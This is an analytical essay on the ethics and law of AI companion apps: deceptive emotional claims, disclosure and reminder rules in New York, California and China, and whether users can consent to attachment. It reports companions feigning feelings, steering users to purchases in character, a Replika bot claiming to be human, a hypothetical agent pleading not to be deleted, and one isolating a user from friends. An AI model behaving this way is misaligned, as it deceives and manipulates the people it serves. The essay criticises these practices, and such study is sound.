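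Shevlin thinks many Replika users are sincere, and cites their grief in 2023, when the company withdrew erotic roleplay. One user said "the person I knew is gone". Grief alone doesn't prove much, since people also mourn cancelled television series. That user's words do suggest more than make-believe, but Shevlin allows for a continuum between make-believe and conviction, and the same person may move along it within a day.

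A user who knowingly takes part in a fiction doesn't give the provider permission for the parts she doesn't know about. Unlike a novel, a conversational AI can collect her secrets and suggest a more expensive subscription in the character's voice. She can knowingly play at being in love without realising that the character is steering her towards a purchase.

### Care that can't be returned

Monti and colleagues object to companions even when users know what they are. Replika's website advertises an "AI companion who cares", but care between people, on their account, comes from a shared experience of need and vulnerability. A chatbot has neither, so it can never return what the user gives. They argue that this dehumanises people in three ways:

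- It invites users to pour their needs into a relationship with nobody on the other side, which offends their dignity.
- It may reshape users' idea of friendship and love to fit what a bot can offer, and lead them to treat other people worse.
- It replaces human company and care with a cheaper substitute.

All three researchers understood how language models work, but their own experience shows that this knowledge does little to protect people against attachment. One of them was disgusted by parts of the app, yet she still began to feel sorry for her confused Replika and bought it some jeans. Another time, she kept chatting for half an hour after her partner had called her to dinner, although she wasn't enjoying the conversation.

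Still, the journals illustrate the argument more than they test it, because they come from three sceptical academics who used one free app for a fortnight in 2023. The claim about dignity, as it stands, also implies that keeping a diary is degrading, since a diary never confides in its owner, and nobody believes that. Replika differs from a diary because it comes with a promise of care, which a provider could stop making.

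The claim about users' idea of friendship is a prediction that researchers could test. Monti and colleagues support it with a correlation between seeing machines as human and dehumanising people, but this doesn't show that either causes the other. Whether an agent replaces human company depends on what the user would have otherwise. If a care home buys an agent so that it can employ fewer staff, residents lose human company, but somebody who talks to one at three in the morning probably doesn't. Monti and colleagues accept that chatbots can console lonely people and help some users practise conversation.

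Sparrow is equally critical of users. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, he argues that cruelty to a robot reflects badly on a person but kindness to one earns no credit, because virtue requires attention to what one is dealing with. That seems harsh on the researcher with the jeans. Her sympathy was surely to her credit, even if it had no proper object, whereas the provider was selling the jeans.

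### When benefits excuse a deception

People accept some deception from one another, including white lies, placebos and the theatre. Bakir and McStay argue that some is acceptable from AI partners too, if it helps the interaction serve the user or entertains people who know what is going on. As a rough guide, they ask whether the user consents to being deceived. They consider deception more serious when it causes distress, when it isn't obvious or when nobody has explained it. They also hold agents to a higher standard once users expect loyalty from them.

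Deception is easiest to justify in an emergency. Bakir and McStay cite researchers who think a rescue robot might need to deceive a panicking victim to calm them. The deception lasts a few minutes, it may save the victim's life, and there is no time for a better method.

A companion's claims to have feelings are much harder to defend by their benefits, because they continue for months and the provider profits from them. A benefit also excuses a deception only if people can't get that benefit honestly. Friendlier agents brought no lasting benefit in the British trial, and "That sounds frightening" may give much of the comfort of "I'm so worried about you." A provider that thinks otherwise would need to compare the effects of the two kinds of reply.

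Bakir and McStay seem to recognise this. Although they defend consensual illusion, they recommend that an agent not feign mental states or report subjective experiences. They allow designers to balance honesty against enjoyment, provided there is no risk of confusion and no real-world consequence. Role play can meet those conditions, but a companion that someone relies on every day will almost always have real-world consequences.

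### If the agent might have feelings

Most of these arguments assume that agents feel nothing. Shevlin thinks this is very probably true of existing systems, but he considers the grounds for saying so fragile because scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. The public is less sceptical. In a study he cites by Colombatto and Fleming, two-thirds of participants agreed at least partly that ChatGPT was conscious. Design may influence such opinions. In the British trial, participants' beliefs about AI consciousness shifted over the month.

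Sparrow acknowledges that his argument would no longer apply if an agent did have experiences. Users could still be wrong about their own companions, though. A system could have experiences without missing anyone, and its statements about missing people might describe those experiences poorly. Some claims are also false on any theory of consciousness. "I've been thinking about you all day" is untrue if the system did nothing concerning that user between her messages, which the provider can check in its logs.

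The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo (2025) propose in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* that designers should make artificial systems that prompt emotional reactions appropriate to the systems' real capacities and moral status. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. A companion that has no interests but begs its user not to delete it provokes too much concern, while a system that could suffer but looked like a spreadsheet would provoke too little. A design can also provoke the wrong kind of reaction, for example by making people pity a system that has interests but isn't sad.

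When nobody knows a system's moral status, the policy seems to imply that its appearance should leave the matter open. The agent shouldn't plead for its life or assure users that it certainly feels nothing. An agent can state this uncertainty more easily than users can match their feelings to it, since people don't feel one-tenth as sorry for something because it has a one-in-ten chance of suffering. Providers also have an interest in the answer, since a company selling romance gains if its agent seems alive, while one running millions of agents for office work gains if they seem like tools.

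Two large developers publicly disagree about AI welfare. Anthropic considers it highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and since 12 November 2026 it has banned sustained and needless cruelty towards them. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, October 2026). He has since called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, December 2026).

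A companion designed according to Suleyman's view would answer "Do you have feelings?" with a plain no. On Anthropic's view, a more accurate answer would be that nobody knows. Neither view supports a companion telling a user that it cried when she logged off.

### A test for each feature

For each feature, a designer can list the beliefs it encourages, then mark which are false and which matter to the user. A belief matters if the user would act differently, or feel wronged, on learning the truth. Which beliefs matter depends on the relationship. A post on the website of the think tank IEET gives the example of a tennis partner who lies about his job and family. The lies hardly affect the pleasure of the game, but they would be serious coming from a close friend.

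Here is how the test might come out for a companion app whose user likes the company and knows that it is an AI.

| Feature | Belief it invites | Is it false? | Does it matter to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds miserable" | The agent has registered bad news | Usually not | Yes, but she isn't misled |
| Pause added before a reply | It is thinking hard | Yes | Rarely |
| "I grew up by the sea", in a story she asked for | The character had a childhood | Only outside the story | No |
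| "I missed you today" | Her absence hurt it | Almost certainly | Yes, if she stays in for its sake |
| "I'll always be here" | The service won't end | Yes | Yes, if she neglects other support |
| "Your secret is safe with me" | Nobody else will read or use it | Depends on the provider | Yes |
| Upgrade suggested in character | It recommends what is good for her | Yes, if a sales target drives it | Yes, it costs her money |

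The designer should remove or correct whatever is both false and important to the user. The added pause is a minor matter, and designers shouldn't confuse it with text that appears gradually. Language models produce their answers piece by piece, so showing the pieces as they arrive needn't mislead anyone, although Bhat and Long treat gradual text as an imitation of typing.

Sometimes designers can prevent the false belief by changing what the machine looks like. Elder (2016) praises Paro, a robot seal for older patients, because few people have met a seal and a realistic robot baby would be more likely to fool patients. A companion app could use a cartoon animal for the same reason, though a false promise of secrecy could still mislead users.

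Designers also shouldn't fill in the last column by guesswork. Asking users whether they know the agent is an AI tests only one belief, probably the one they are most likely to get right. Designers can learn more by asking what users think the agent does after they close the app, who can read the conversation, and what would happen to it if the company were sold. The team then needs to compare users' answers with the true ones, and may have to get the last two from the company's lawyers.

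## Telling users that the agent is not human

Disclosure means telling users that an agent is an AI and what it can and cannot do. It is the obvious remedy when users believe something false about the agent. A reminder is a repeated disclosure. Laws on companion apps mostly require providers to disclose only that the agent isn't human. Most people who seek out a companion app already know this, so it isn't clear that reminders help them.

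### What to disclose, when, and in whose voice

The shortest disclosure states only that no human is replying. A longer one adds that the agent has no feelings. According to *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025), North Carolina's proposed SB 624 would go further by requiring providers to explain that a companion is a statistical model designed to mimic conversation, with no personal preferences and no emotions like love or lust. Frei and Sparzynski, doctoral researchers in law, favour fuller wording because advertisements often suggest that companions do have feelings.

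A provider that shares Anthropic's uncertainty about its models' moral status couldn't honestly state as fact that its agent feels nothing. It could still tell users that the agent doesn't think about them between messages, which company runs the agent, who can read the conversations, and that the company may change or close the service. New York and California don't require notices to include these facts.

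A notice at sign-up reaches everyone before they become attached, but many will click past it and forget it. Reminders at fixed intervals are easy for a regulator to check, but they arrive regardless of what the user has just written. A provider can instead send a reminder when a user shows signs of distress or dependence. These reminders reach the people lawmakers worry about most, but the provider has to monitor users' emotions, and a reminder may arrive when the user is least able to cope with it.

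The disclosure can come from the interface, as a banner or pop-up, or from the agent itself. Interface text is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. An agent can fit the disclosure into the conversation, where the user is more likely to read it, but the agent can also soften the message. An agent that says "I'm only an AI, but I'll always be here for you" discloses that it is an AI while inviting the user to depend on it. Agents can also make false statements, as a Replika chatbot did when it called itself a real person.

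Providers can put the required notice in the interface and still train the agent to answer honestly when someone asks what it is. Frei and Sparzynski recommend that all companions answer this question honestly, and say that Utah already requires something similar of mental health chatbots.

### The rules in New York, California and China

The table compares the main rules on telling users that an agent is AI.

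| Who the rule protects | What the provider must tell them | When |
|---|---|---|
| All users in New York | They aren't communicating with a human | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues |
| All users in California | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | If a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human |
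| Known minors in California, under SB 243 | They are dealing with AI, and should take a break | A disclosure, then a reminder at least every three hours |
| Users in China | They are dealing with AI, not a real person | No fixed interval, but a pop-up if they show signs of excessive dependence |

The New York law now in force, the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), requires providers to state clearly and conspicuously that the user isn't communicating with a human. It doesn't prescribe the wording, so providers don't have to take a position on machine feelings. The law is easy to confuse with a March 2025 bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), which would have made providers announce, either aloud or in bold capitals of at least 16 points, that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion".

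California's legislators also narrowed their rule. An earlier version of SB 243, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, required a notice at the start and every three hours for all users. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's legal archive as *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, requires the three-hour reminder only for users the provider knows are minors. A companion app that makes clear that it is artificial may never have to remind an adult.

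SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, will change the rule for minors again. According to the chaptered text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026), the act deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. From 1 July 2027, providers that admit children must instead give them a notice in suitable language and repeat it "periodically during extended interactions", with no set number of hours. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the agent from claiming to a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion.

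The deletion has no start date of its own, and California acts usually take effect on 1 January after signing. If the deletion does too, California will have no statutory reminder for minors in the first half of 2027, so providers would be wise to keep the old reminder running.

China has also changed its two-hour prompt. The draft of December 2025 would have required providers to tell people at login, and again every two hours, that they were using AI, as Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* reported. Under Article 18 of the final Measures, the prompt after every two consecutive hours is about how long the person has been using the service. Latham & Watkins lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of excessive dependence, so providers might not have to show it to everyone. Showing it to everyone would be safer and wouldn't require providers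 to decide who is dependent.

Suppose an adult talks to a clearly labelled companion app from 8 p.m. until 2.30 a.m. In New York, the provider must tell him at 8 p.m., 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. that he is not talking to a human. In California, it probably doesn't have to notify him. In China, it must make sure he knows that he is talking to an AI and, if he seems dependent, tell him at 10 p.m., midnight and 2 a.m. how long he has been using the app.

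Timed reminders mostly reach people who have very long conversations, so they can miss people who depend on an agent but use it in short sessions. Someone in New York who opens the same app 20 times a day for ten minutes each time spends more than three hours on it but may get only one notice a day.

### The case for telling users

Disclosure prevents outright impersonation, which Frei and Sparzynski think is the main aim of these laws. A person who thinks a human is writing to them may wait for a meeting that can't happen, or send money to someone who doesn't exist. A single notice would correct that belief while barely inconveniencing anyone else. Washington's law addresses impersonation more directly. According to Tobey and colleagues, it goes furthest of the twelve state laws by requiring providers to prevent their agents from expressly claiming to be human to any user, not just to minors.

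Disclosure also helps people plan. A user who knows that their confidant is a commercial AI service can work out that it might close, that it can't drive them to hospital, and that it may not keep their secrets as a therapist must. The provider could state these limits directly, so that users don't have to infer them from the word "AI".

Repeated reminders need a further justification, because a user who understood the first notice learns nothing new from the next. Their defenders can say that, if Shevlin is right, people drift between make-believe and conviction, so someone who starts a conversation pretending may be less sure a few hours later. A reminder also interrupts the conversation for only a few seconds. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on reminders changing what users believe or do, which needs to be tested.

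### The case against repeated reminders

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against relying on mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026. They think lawmakers have assumed that users who remember they are talking to a chatbot will become less attached to it, according to *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a press release from Laestadius's university, UW-Milwaukee. Laestadius says the evidence doesn't currently support this assumption.

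Both researchers worked on *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022), a study of mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika, and neither defends companion apps. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts. The table separates the evidence for their claims from what is still conjecture. It presents the evidence as they describe it in the release and in *Ask the expert*, Higley's (2026) interview with Campos-Castillo.

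| Claim | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders may not prevent attachment | In several studies, people attached to chatbots already knew they weren't human | That a reminder adds nothing to what users know |
| Reminders may encourage riskier confidences | People confide in chatbots because they expect no judgement or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment | That a reminder makes anyone confide more |
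| Reminders may deepen distress | Some users feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't human | That a reminder makes this sadness worse |
| Reminders may increase the risk of suicide | A young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality | That a reminder can prompt such thoughts |

The first claim has the strongest evidence, which is consistent with the British trial. Participants in that trial had signed up to talk to an AI and still became sadder each week about stopping. But studies of attached users leave out people who stayed unattached because they kept in mind that the agent was not human, so these studies can't show how many such people there are.

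The claim about confiding fits badly with the first one. If users already know that the agent isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to trust it with a secret. The researchers could answer that a reminder makes users think about that fact as they decide what to type. That is possible, but it might equally remind them that a company stores the conversation. Frei and Sparzynski cite studies in which people who knew that a system was artificial trusted it more and disclosed more to it, particularly if they were socially anxious. But those findings are about knowing what the system is, and they don't show what a third reminder in one evening would do.

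The claim about suicide is the most serious and has the least evidence. Campos-Castillo also points to press coverage of two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots. Both had written about "shifting", an online community's term for moving to another reality. She says it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles led to both. None of this shows that a reminder harmed anyone, but it is still a good reason not to tell a person in despair, in capital letters, that their only companion can't feel anything.

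In the interview, Campos-Castillo attributes the wording "unable to feel human emotion" to New York's law. That wording comes from the Assembly bill, so the criticism applies less strongly to the law as enacted. A statement that no human is replying is still unwelcome to a lonely person, but it doesn't deny that the agent cares.

Experts disagree about when to remind users that an agent is not human. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where misplaced trust can do the most damage. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be less harmful in less intense conversations, and more distressing when someone has come to the chatbot because they feel alone. Both positions are plausible, but they would lead designers to show reminders in nearly opposite situations.

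Campos-Castillo said in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from becoming attached, and Laestadius called finding the best way to remind people "a critical research priority". A provider could test different reminders by randomly assigning users to them. New York law requires reminders, but a provider there could compare two wordings, or hourly reminders with reminders every three hours. In California, it could include a group of adults who get no reminders, provided that nobody would mistake the agent for a human.

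Such a trial would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the British trial, between users of friendly and distant agents in signs of dependence. Even then, the provider would learn little about the most serious risk, which is that a reminder causes a crisis. If that happened to one user in 10,000, a group of 1,700 would most likely include no cases.

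### Knowing what it is and feeling that it is someone

Feelings don't always go away once people correct the beliefs behind them, although reminders are based on the idea that they do. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal.

Conversation may have a similar effect, since a notice doesn't stop people from seeing a mind in whatever talks to them. According to a post on Oxford's Uehiro blog, this tendency may be irresistible, and a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may not be enough to protect users from it. The post's suggested remedy borrows from methods for combating misinformation, though by its own account even this may fail.

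Some users notice a conflict between knowing that the agent is not human and feeling attached to it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people's relationships with chatbots, reports cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. Other users act on their attachment anyway, like the researcher who bought her Replika some jeans.

The comparison with the illusion is imperfect because the drawing stays the same, whereas a provider can weaken the feeling by changing what the agent writes. In the British trial, people became less attached to distant agents than to friendly ones, although both groups knew they were talking to AI. Reminders therefore work well for users who misunderstand what the agent is, but probably do little for those who already understand. If the agent keeps telling users that it missed them, it undermines the reminders a designer relies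 on to prevent dependence.

### A reminder at one in the morning

Suppose a recently divorced man in New York has been talking to a companion app since 10 p.m. Just before 1 a.m., he writes that this is the only proper conversation he has had all week. The app is now due to give its three-hour reminder that it is not human.

The first version is a banner: "You are not communicating with a human."

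The disclosure follows the law almost word for word, and the user can read it in a second and carry on. It contains no assumptions about how he feels or what he should do. But he already knows what it says, and after what he has just written, it could seem like a cruel correction.

The second version is also a banner: "This is an AI service run by Example Ltd, not a human. You've been chatting for three hours. Your conversation will be here tomorrow if you'd like to stop for tonight."

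This notice gives the user facts he may not have had in mind, including the time, and makes it easier to go to bed without feeling that he will lose something. It also reminds him that a company is involved. The promise about tomorrow has to be true, so the provider can't use it the night before a major update. He may also be quicker to dismiss a longer notice unread.

In the third version, the agent tells him, "I'm an AI, not a human, so I can't meet you for coffee. We can keep talking about the week, or work out who might be free on Saturday."

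He will probably read this disclosure because it is part of the conversation. It mentions a practical limit, which is easier to hear than a statement that nobody cares, and it gives him something to do about being alone. But if nobody is free on Saturday, the suggestion may hurt more than the banner would. The model could also omit the disclosure or bury it, and a regulator might not accept a clause in a chat message as "clear and conspicuous".

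The second version seems the best default, since the provider controls the wording and the man can use the information. The provider can also choose a better moment for it, because New York's law sets only the longest permitted gap between notifications. The app could have shown the banner at 12.30, while he was complaining about a football result. It can't delay the banner past the limit until he feels better, because the section on notifications makes no exception for distress.

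The user may well answer any of the three reminders with "I know". If he then asks the agent whether it cares about him, its reply will probably affect him more than the reminder did, and New York's notification rule doesn't cover that reply.

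## Whether a user can consent to becoming attached

A man who answers "I know" when reminded that he is talking to a program is probably right. He chose to talk to it, and he may feel that the rest is his own business. The provider can likewise argue in its defence that he is an adult and he agreed. That defence works only if his consent was valid and covered what the provider went on to do.

### What consent does

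A dentist who drills a person's tooth commits assault unless that person has consented. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, explains this in terms of rights. People have rights over their bodies and property, and consent waives some of them for a particular purpose. A customer who lets a hairdresser touch her hair hasn't agreed to let him touch the rest of her body, and she can normally change her mind halfway through.

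Consent removes only the complaint that somebody acted without permission. It doesn't make the act wise or good for the person who consented. A patient who consented to dental work, for example, can still complain that the dentist did it badly.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), a standard work in medical ethics, distinguishes two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits something, with substantial understanding and without anyone controlling the decision. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. A user who taps "agree" can easily consent in the second sense but not the first.

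Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent. On an undemanding view, the person must understand only that someone is asking their permission, how to refuse, and what they would be permitting. On a demanding view, they must know enough to choose in line with their own values. Valid consent doesn't require knowing everything. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the example of an experimental vaccine trial, which exists to discover facts that no participant could know beforehand, yet people usually think that participants can validly consent.

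Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, goes further, arguing that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a person's decision less autonomous. Even if Taylor is right, that doesn't excuse a provider that keeps users ignorant. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, separate what the person consenting must understand from what the person asking for consent must disclose. A provider that hides something important fails the second requirement, even if most users would have skipped the notice.

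### Four things a user might agree to

The simplest thing a user can agree to is using the app, which means exchanging messages with it and letting the provider process them. A user might also agree to be influenced by its design, for instance by a voice the provider chose because people talk to it for longer. Beyond that, a user might agree to the risk of becoming attached, or to the attachment itself.

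Users can't consent in the ordinary way to becoming attached, because people don't choose when to form an attachment. Consent also gives permission for someone else's conduct, and attachment is a state the user enters rather than something the provider does. Users can permit the conduct that makes attachment likely and accept the risk. Similarly, a boxer agrees to let his opponent hit him and accepts the risk of concussion, but he hasn't agreed to be concussed or to let the promoter bet that he will be.

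Many users never even consider the risk of becoming attached. Someone who agreed to use a general assistant for help with spreadsheets has hardly agreed to the possibility of grieving for it.

### The user cannot foresee the bond

1. To consent validly, a person must understand what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can understand an attachment to an agent, or know what they will care about once they have it, until it happens.
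3. So nobody can validly consent to it in advance.

The second premise draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches people something they can learn only by having it and also changes their core preferences. Her main real example is having a first child. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) also imagines that Dracula offers to make someone a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, but a human can't know what being a vampire is like, and the bite may have twisted the vampires' desires. Contented users of companion apps are a little like the vampires, because the relationship they recommend may have changed what they want from a relationship.

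Paul argues that people facing a transformative experience lack the information they need to choose rationally if they choose by imagining how each future would feel. This does not by itself show that their consent is invalid. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023) comes close to that claim for medicine, arguing that the principle of informed consent handles transformative experiences poorly, especially as clinicians have more power and expertise than patients.

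The argument proves too much. If consent were invalid whenever people didn't know what an experience would be like or who they would be afterwards, nobody could validly enter a first marriage. People also fall in love, take religious vows and have children without knowing these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses all three kinds of change, and adds that even art and fiction may transform people.

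The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because a person can understand that an outcome is unknown. Daniel Villiger has defended informed consent to transformative medical treatments, and *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier, 2025) discusses his argument that ignorance nobody can remove doesn't necessarily invalidate consent. The kind of ignorance matters, and *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* distinguishes holding a false belief from suspending judgement. A user who thinks "I can't tell how this will affect me" understands their position fairly well, unlike one who thinks "I could never get attached to software", which seems to be a common mistake. Hasselberger quotes a person who had friends and family and "never thought" they would have anything like a close friendship with an AI companion until they had one.

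People who refuse an AI companion can't foresee the effects of that choice either. A lonely man, for example, can't know how another year of evenings alone would affect him. A post on a BMJ blog makes the same point about abortion. People who want extra safeguards for abortion because its effects are hard to foresee rarely ask for them when a woman continues a pregnancy, which is at least as unpredictable.

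Still, the provider can remove some of the user's ignorance, because it has seen what happened to earlier users. It can't tell a newcomer what the bond will feel like, but it may be able to say how many people find it hard to stop. The British trial estimated how many people came to like a friendly agent less but were sadder to stop, and that estimate would help someone decide whether to start. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss argues that people can apply such odds to themselves only if they can rule out being exceptional. A very lonely user may well be exceptional without knowing it.

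### Deception about something decisive

1. A person whom someone deceives about a deal breaker does not validly consent.
2. Some providers deceive users about things that are deal breakers for them.
3. So those users have not validly consented.

A deal breaker is a fact that would make someone refuse if they knew it. In one of Dougherty's examples, a man agrees to have his hair dyed chestnut brown, but the person dyeing it secretly uses pink. He gave permission only for brown, so he didn't consent to the pink dye. In another, a man who loathes Chihuahuas lends his flat key to a friend who has lied to him that her Chihuahua is a Great Dane. Dougherty argues that consent to sex works the same way, even when the lie is about something as minor as a person's job or whether they like animals, because each person decides which facts matter to them.

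On this view, a woman who tells a companion app about her marriage has not consented to staff reading the conversation if she would never have told it had she known they could. This is true even if other users wouldn't mind.

Critics think Dougherty's account makes too much consent invalid. *Consent and deception* objects that it covers every kind of deception about deal breakers, although some deception helps people get along. Bromwich and Millum accept his conclusion about lies but reject his explanation. Suppose a woman agrees to store a friend's antique skis, and neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. She would have refused had she known, so Dougherty has to say that her consent was invalid, though her friend is blameless. They also think that, on his account, many acts that people merely regret would count as violations of their rights.

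Their own explanation is that deception makes consent invalid when it gives the deceiver illegitimate control. This happens when the person asking for consent lies about a fact that determines whether the other person agrees, and has reason to think that it does. The woman with the skis consented validly, since her friend knew no more than she did. A provider usually knows more than its users. If its own tests show that customers cancel when they learn how it uses their conversations, it has strong reason to think that fact is decisive.

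This is a serious objection to dishonest products, but an honest provider can avoid it. The objection is also weaker against a line such as "I missed you" if the line doesn't deceive the user.

### A design that works on the user's judgement

1. Agreement counts only if the person can weigh what is happening and refuse it.
2. A design that encourages attachment makes people judge the agent more kindly and find it harder to refuse.
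3. So the better the design works, the less the user's continued agreement proves.

Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024), in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, suspect that the allure of AI companions makes users' consent illusory. They describe the companions as "simultaneously superior and submissive", since the companions draw on all of human culture yet give users whatever they want, and ask whether anyone can "meaningfully consent to engaging in an AI relationship" under such an imbalance of power. Their research found that people who see or want caring motives in an AI use language that brings out caring replies, which can create an echo chamber of affection.

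Users also can't see how the influence works. In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) argues that users can't give informed consent because they have little view of how the characters are made, tuned and moderated. Bhat also analysed an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users and found recurring accounts of compulsive use and confusion about boundaries. The survey can't show how common these experiences are among all users, but the point about opacity doesn't depend on that.

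A defender of user consent can reply that influence is not the same as control. Novelists, preachers and good hosts try to affect people's feelings, and adults remain responsible for what they do under such influence. Adults may even agree to something that impairs their judgement for a while. A person who orders a fourth whisky knows roughly what it will do, and few people would say the barman wronged them by pouring it.

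But the whisky drinker hasn't agreed to whatever someone proposes to him later that night. If the barman waits until the drinker is drunk and then sells him a share in a holiday flat, the earlier order doesn't make the sale fair. Similarly, a user who accepts that an agent will win their affection hasn't given the provider permission to use that affection to obtain more money or more secrets.

When users first download an agent, attachment hasn't affected their judgement, but they don't know what the bond will be like. Six months later they do know, but they are already attached when they judge it. Consent at either point is therefore weaker than the provider would like, though the later consent is more reliable if the user has first spent some time away from the agent.

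### Loneliness and the lack of alternatives

1. A choice is voluntary only if the person has an acceptable alternative.
2. For some lonely people, the alternative to an AI companion is no company.
3. So their choice of a companion is not voluntary.

Mahari and Pataranutaporn give particular weight to people for whom the alternative is "nothing at all". Monti and colleagues add that products such as Replika aim their promises of a caring companion at lonely people in particular, so people who lack alternatives are a target market rather than a few chance customers.

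The first premise is false, however. A patient with only one possible treatment has no acceptable alternative, but surgeons still treat the patient as able to consent. A paper on duress by Dougherty explains why. In its example, a customer demands to enter the VIP area of a nightclub that is short of money. He threatens to stop coming in one version and to spread false rumours in the other. Either would cost the club $1,000. The owner gives in both times, but validly consents only in the first case. The obvious difference is that customers may take their business elsewhere but may not slander people. The size of the pressure can't explain why only the first consent is valid, because it is the same in both cases.

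A provider that offers company to a lonely person isn't threatening them. Loneliness doesn't make people incompetent to choose, just as hunger doesn't make them unable to buy bread. The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that people should consider what AI companions could offer the lonely before recoiling from them. Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025) notes that people with money may be able to afford psychotherapy, and others have loving friends and families to talk to. Telling someone who has neither that they are too lonely to choose a chatbot would take away one of their options and be slightly insulting.

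The reply fails if the provider helps to cause the loneliness. If an agent tells a user that her friends are tired of her, and she stops seeing them and relies on the agent instead, the provider has created the pressure it profits from. This case is much closer to the rumours than to the boycott. A bargain can also be unfair even when the consent is valid. A stranded driver who pays ten times the normal price for a tow has consented, but the tow-truck company has still taken advantage of him.

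### The provider can change the terms alone

1. Consent covers a particular kind of conduct, and the person can withdraw it.
2. A provider can change the agent, the price or its use of data after the user is attached, when leaving costs the user much more.
3. So the original agreement doesn't cover what happens after a change.

Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* describes an OpenAI report in which casual users didn't mind changes in a chatbot's tone or voice, but the 1% who used it most wanted its personality to stay the same.

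Providers would point out that users accepted terms that allow changes. Agreeing to open-ended terms can be sensible. A patient can let a surgeon deal with whatever she finds, and software would quickly become unsafe if every repair needed a new agreement from each customer. But the surgeon's discretion is for treating the patient, and it doesn't extend to whatever would suit the hospital. Similarly, a clause allowing "changes to the service" is reasonable for fixing faults or removing a dangerous feature, but it would be strange to read it as letting a provider make a chatbot that users know as a friendly listener start selling them things.

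### Clicking "agree"

1. Users agree to a companion by accepting its terms on a screen.
2. Agreement given this way is usually unwitting, coerced or incapacitated.
3. So it is usually not valid consent.

*The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (Richards and Hartzog, 2019) describes three defects in consent. Consent is unwitting if people don't understand what they are agreeing to, coerced if they would lose too much by refusing, and incapacitated if they belong to a group, such as young children, who can't give it. The paper is about privacy, but consent to using a single AI companion can have all three defects. A new user may accept the terms without reading them. If the provider changes the terms a year later, the user must accept the new ones or lose the companion. Some of the users who accept will also be as young as 12.

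Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue in "The Pathologies of Digital Consent" that digital consent is most likely to be valid when people make the choice rarely, can easily imagine the possible harm, and have an incentive to take the decision seriously. Signing up for a companion app meets the first condition at best. New users enjoying a first conversation will find it hard to imagine being distressed over a program, and an app that is free to try gives them little reason to stop and think.

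Concerns about consent extend well beyond AI companions. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes American law as relying more and more on consent just as doubts grow about whether consent can serve that role. *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* (Lemley) reports that privacy scholars are abandoning the system of notice and consent because it does so little to protect privacy. *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019) argues that this system harms consumers by burdening them with decisions they can't meaningfully make.

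Others think consent is worth repairing. Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, agree that consent's present power is "pure illusion", but blame mechanisms that change people's legal position without requiring them to actually consent. Richards and Hartzog also don't want to abandon consent, but they object to relying on it where it works badly.

It seems that users can consent to becoming attached to a companion app, even though a careless tap on a consent button is poor evidence that they have. A user who has read about the risks, tried the app for a week, talked it over with a sister and gone back to it has consented to something, and tapping the button was only a small part of that. How a provider should ask for consent is a practical question about what it shows users and how easily they can withdraw.

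### Which objections apply to people too

An argument that makes human love impermissible has gone wrong somewhere, so it is worth checking each objection against ordinary relationships.

| Objection | Between people | With a commercial companion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee the bond | Applies equally | The provider has seen how earlier users fared |
| Deception about something decisive | Applies to anyone who lies | One false line can reach millions of users |
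| Influence on judgement | Infatuation has the same effect | The provider can test which lines keep people talking |
| Loneliness | People marry to escape it | The provider may earn more if the user stays lonely |
| Terms that one side can change | Partners change, and leave | One company can change every user's companion overnight |
| Clicking "agree" | Hardly applies | Applies fully |

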